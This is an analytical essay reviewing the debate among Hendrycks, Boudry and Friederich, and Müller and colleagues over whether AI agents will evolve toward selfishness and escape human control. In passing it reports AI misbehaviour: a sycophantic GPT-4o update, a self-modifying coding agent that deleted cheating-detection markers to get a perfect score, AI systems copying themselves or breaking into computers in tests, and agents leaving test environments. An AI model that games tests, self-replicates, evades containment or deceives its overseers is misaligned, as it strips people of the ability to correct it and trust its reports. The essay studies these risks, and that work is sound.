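His historical evidence is the way AI has changed. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor expected. At each stage the systems performed better, but developers understood less about how they worked.

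Opacity looks like a correlated trait in this history, because developers chose the methods that performed best and those methods happened to be harder to understand. The loss of understanding is real, but developers still decided which models to train and release, so it is weaker evidence that they lost control of the copying.

The spread of short-video feeds is better evidence for Hendrycks's argument, because competition from TikTok left Meta's managers with fewer attractive options, but they still controlled every version of their own feed. The Mirai botnet is closer to the situation Hendrycks fears, because nobody could withdraw its code once it was public. Developers who publish a model's parameters give up control in the same way.

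Boudry and Friederich give aviation and nuclear power as counterexamples. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

A plane crash is public, though, and investigators can usually establish the cause. Many failures of AI agents may be harder to notice. In the arithmetic market that never charged agents for mistakes, accuracy collapsed. Competition probably improves safety when customers or regulators can see failures and penalize them. Boudry and Friederich accept that this will be harder for AI than for aviation, because AI has so many uses and engineers understand it less well.

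### Whether selection favours selfish agents

Hendrycks compares an agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when nobody is watching, so he expects it to do better in general.

Whether law-abiding agents gain share over agents that secretly break the law depends on how often people catch the law-breakers. Suppose that law-abiding agents win enough work for their numbers to grow by 5% a month, and that the law-breakers would grow by 8% if none were caught. The law-abiding agents then gain share only if people detect and delete more than about 2.8% of the law-breakers each month.

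The closed experiments also suggest that the behavior that evolves depends on what brings success. Parasites evolved in Tierra, where programs succeeded only by making copies. In the arithmetic market, one payment rule produced careful agents and another produced careless ones. Neither rule produced agents that tried to preserve themselves, but the agents had no way to do so.

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He argues that agents will undergo selection because they meet Lewontin's conditions, which breeding also meets. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals and parasites, whose reproduction nobody directs. Hendrycks ignores the difference between directed and undirected reproduction because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that this difference does not affect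 whether selection occurs, but they think it determines which traits selection favours.

This is a strong objection to the general claim that selection produces selfishness. It does not rule out the narrower claim that poorly monitored markets will favour some harmful behaviour, and the example of the law-breaking agents supports that claim.

It also doesn't follow that successful agents will be influential. The most numerous agents may do minor work, while a few carefully supervised ones run power grids or banks. Hendrycks expects agents that seek power to end up with more of it, but that depends on whether the people who grant access to important systems notice what the agents are doing.

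### The argument from domestication

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is the best comparison for AI. An animal population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it regains that control. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Developers decide which systems to build and release, and most customers want systems that obey them, so Boudry and Friederich expect a visibly selfish system to be at a disadvantage.

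One objection is that an intelligent agent might work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its selfishness. One reply is that it would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes the trait that selection is supposed to explain. For selection to explain the deception, each generation would have to be slightly more deceptive than the last, without designers noticing and selecting against it.

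The reply works against deception in which an agent conceals a plan, but selection can also favour a misleading appearance without any hidden aim. Hendrycks lists "appearing useful" separately from being useful among the traits that could help a product spread. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o fits this description even if the model was not scheming. OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, which also supports the view that AI was still domesticated.

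Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks less than the two papers' titles suggest. They accept that AI systems could develop the traits Hendrycks fears if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They add that very intelligent systems might direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian, but not necessarily safer for people.

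### Later users and imperfect containment

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They consider the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring.

Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk or wool, which did not make the animals harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that the researchers expect this to also make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

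Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill does not automatically make a program try to escape. But a chess program chooses only chess moves, and nothing it learns about chess would help it copy a file or persuade a person. Skill at programming and dealing with people could help an agent do both. Chess is therefore a weak test of the link that Müller and colleagues describe, though they have not shown that selecting for ability makes agents try to escape.

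Their next objection is that the company that builds a model is only one of several selectors. In a passage Boudry quotes, they argue that even if companies select for docility, platforms may later select for engagement or for "evasion of filters", and attackers may select for offensive ability. The history of Mirai makes it plausible that these later stages could bring back traits the developer had removed.

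Boudry agrees that this could do harm but considers it breeding by people with bad intentions, and compares it to tobacco companies' design of addictive cigarettes. He also argues that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that one kind of AI will dominate, just as dog breeders' different tastes produced many kinds of dog. That seems right if the breeders' aims differ. But if most platforms earn money from attention, thousands of separate decisions can favour the same trait, as the spread of short videos showed.

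The most distinctive argument in *Evolvable AI* is that any imperfect method of containing agents will select most strongly for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If one in 10,000 copies of an agent has a heritable trait that lets it survive a clean-up that deletes 99% of the others, resistant copies will make up about 1% of the survivors. If the population then regrows in the same proportions after each clean-up, resistant copies will be about half of the survivors after the second clean-up and 99% after the third.

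Takedowns can select for resistance only if copies inherit it, and botnet takedowns produced little sign of inherited resistance. Anyone who launched fresh copies of an open AI model would also dilute a resistant population, as newcomers using old code can do with botnets. The danger is real for agents that pass on useful changes, but the botnet evidence suggests that imperfect containment alone does not create it.

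Müller and colleagues think an agent can be dangerous without being very intelligent. Their example, reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. An efficient self-copying system would also compete with people for resources, whatever its aims. If that is right, showing that AI systems have no selfish desires would not prove that uncontrolled copying is safe.

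### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July with a reply. The reply quotes his view that the original paper overstated how close we are to a "dangerous Darwinian regime."

Müller and colleagues answered that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone precautions when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They repeated their warning against judging complex systems only by outward behaviour, and added that a system's usefulness may conflict with how easy it is to control. They also cited tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledged that this ability did not come from evolution, but argued that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

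That fairly describes what the tests show, but nobody has reported copies that inherited useful differences and survived outside human control long enough for those differences to spread.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds to the reply by objecting that the precautionary principle tends to count the risks of a new technology but not the harm of going without it. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power and to genetically modified rice that could have prevented blindness. He still accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may justify special caution.

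He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with misleading markings need not intend anything, but its genes spread because the markings fool predators. He argues that a language model gains nothing comparable because, once a company has deployed it, "nothing about its future propagation" depends on whether it deceives anyone.

This last point is too strong, because deployed models can affect which models people copy next. Companies compare versions by how users respond to them, so they can end up releasing a version more widely because it misleads users into rating it highly. Customers can also renew or cancel a service based on what an agent tells them about its work. These effects may be weaker than the selection that shaped a moth's wings, and developers often select against deception when they discover it.

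Boudry and his critics mostly agree about policy. He supports their proposal to ban the release of self-copying agents, and thinks some will eventually escape or be released on purpose. Müller and colleagues go further and want AI reproduction to remain under "absolute and complete" central human control, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They also propose that regulators treat model variants as genetic material. Such rules would be hard to apply to models that anyone can already download.

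### What decades of malware can show

Boudry expects that feral AI systems would start an arms race rather than a catastrophe. He calls computer viruses their closest analogue. A new virus may have an advantage for a while, but defenders catch up long before it reaches every computer. Although some viruses change their own code, none has done truly catastrophic damage in several decades.

The record is reassuring about the kinds of malware that existed. But the viruses that changed their own code mostly changed only its appearance, so defenders rarely faced a program that was acquiring new abilities. Programmers wrote both the malware and the defenses, and most attackers could not produce new versions much faster than defenders could respond.

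The attackers' motives also limited the damage. The people behind Conficker and Mirai wanted to make money from infected computers, so they needed those computers, and the internet, to keep working. Boudry notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and the comparison has some force because a self-copying agent would also depend on electricity and working machines. But an agent that needs computers in general may still damage the particular hospital or bank whose machines it occupies.

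Defenders made large Windows worms rarer, but they did not stop botnets of household devices from growing. Security improved most where a company such as Microsoft could change millions of machines at once.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence about rare disasters than it seems. About 38 years have passed since the Morris worm. If a catastrophe had a constant 7.6% chance each year, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through 38 years without one. The record makes frequent catastrophes unlikely, but it cannot rule out catastrophes that happen every few decades, and the yearly risk may change if attackers start using better tools.

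Boudry thinks a rogue AI could win permanently only if it improved too quickly for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the rogue ones, so his forecast depends on future defences as well as on what happened with viruses. Those defences could work well because defenders would have legal access to far more computing power.

### Harm from breeder selection alone

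Recommender feeds are better evidence that harm can arise even when people control every copy of the software. The companies chose their own ranking formulas, with no blind selection among algorithms, and ranking by engagement still made feeds angrier.

A company's intention to make money explains why it measures engagement, but not which traits come with engagement. This is a problem for Boudry's comparison with tobacco companies, since he attributes the harm from bred AI to human intentions such as profit-making. The result is closer to what Darwin called unconscious selection. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* explains that Darwin gave unconscious selection a fundamental role in the history of domestication, because natural selection continued to act even in surroundings that people had created.

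The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example closer to autonomous agents. In this research system, coding agents rewrite their own code and pass on the changes if they do well in programming tests. Müller and colleagues consider it a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that it is still breeding because people chose the tests. He is right, but people's control over the copying did not prevent unwanted behaviour. Lo and Zhao report that one descendant achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use.

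Neither example shows that breeding leads to a loss of control, because Facebook could stop rewarding the angry reaction and researchers could discard the cheating agent. Feeds therefore support Hendrycks's claim that competition can spread harmful traits nobody intended, but not his prediction that the results will resist human control.

### Agents that improve on purpose

AI agents may be able to improve themselves, whereas worms improved only when a programmer changed them. The model by Lo and Zhao shows how much this could affect the speed of change.

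In the model, each member of a population chooses one of two actions, and only those who chose the action that succeeds in that generation leave offspring. The chance that the first action succeeds has just risen from 40% to 60%. A line of descent grows fastest in the long run if 60% of its members choose the first action, because some members then succeed whichever action succeeds. One member in 10,000 belongs to a line that already does this, while the rest belong to lines in which 40% still choose the first action.

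The population's lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of its distance from the best behaviour. Reducing the loss to 1% of its starting level therefore means closing about nine tenths of that distance.

| Type of change | What happens in each generation | Average generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The well-adapted line grows about 8% faster than the other | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Members of the other line also learn, close 10% of their remaining gap and pass this on | 22 |
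| Agent-directed | They also try one new variant, which closes up to half of the gap before they learn | 6.2 |

In the Lamarckian case, if each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap, about 10% of the original gap is left after 22 generations (0.9^22 ≈ 0.10). Darwinian change is slow because the well-adapted line has to grow from 0.01% of the population to about 90%. Agents that try ten variants per generation instead of one need only 3.9 generations.

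These numbers come from an invented example and are not a forecast for AI. The model assumes that every variant is an improvement, whereas most random changes to ordinary code break the program. The model is therefore more relevant to agents that can tell which changes are likely to help.

Agents can also improve faster towards the wrong goal. Suppose the test used to evaluate variants favours choosing the first action 55% of the time, when the correct rate is 60%. With the same settings, the agents cover 99% of the distance to this wrong target in about 11 generations. The line with the correct behaviour then grows only about 0.5% faster than they do, and takes roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population. Trying more variants only brings the agents to the wrong target sooner.

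In this model, natural selection eventually corrects the error because it favours the behaviour the designers intended. A real market may not correct it. If customers judge agents by the same misleading signs that the developers' tests measure, the agents that spread will share the error. Lo and Zhao therefore recommend independent evaluation and want people to keep the power to reject changes that an AI system makes to itself.

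### Other differences from worms and feeds

Besides the ability to improve themselves, AI agents differ from earlier software in ways that could make them more or less dangerous.

| | Earlier software | AI agents | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of abilities | A worm had a fixed set of methods | One agent can attempt many kinds of task | Higher |
| Access | A feed could only choose what to show | Owners may give agents money, accounts and tools | Higher |
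| Original purpose | Authors designed worms to spread | Most developers train agents to follow instructions | Lower |
| Hardware | Cheap devices could run a worm | Capable agents need powerful computers | Lower, for now |
| Correction | Nobody could recall published malware | Developers can replace models on their own servers | Lower, except for open models |

The need for computing power limits both copying and self-improvement. Lo and Zhao describe how roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for about 88 hours to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down under smooth external forcing. That is equivalent to one agent working for about a century. An agent that had escaped its developers would struggle to obtain that much computing power unnoticed. Conficker could survive on neglected machines because it used little of their capacity, whereas an agent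 running a large model would slow them down or increase the electricity bill.

This protection weakens as small models become more capable. A population of them spread across slow household devices might copy itself and persist for years, like Conficker, but have too little computing power to test improvements. Rapid adaptation could therefore require much more hardware than persistence.

Retraining gives developers a form of control that the owners of infected computers never had. Boudry points out that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by training it out of later releases. A company can also replace a faulty model for all its users at once, whereas the people fighting Conficker had to wait for owners to clean millions of machines. But developers can train out only the behaviour they detect, and they cannot retrain copies on other people's computers. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed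 that agents had left their test environments, so developers cannot assume that their containment works.

These differences make it hard to judge an agent from its model alone. The same model might answer questions on a company's server, where engineers approve every update, or run on rented machines with permission to copy itself and pass changes on to its copies. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around a model. For an autonomous agent, such an assessment could record whether it can start new copies, whether those copies inherit its changes, who decides which copies keep running, and whether anyone can stop them all.
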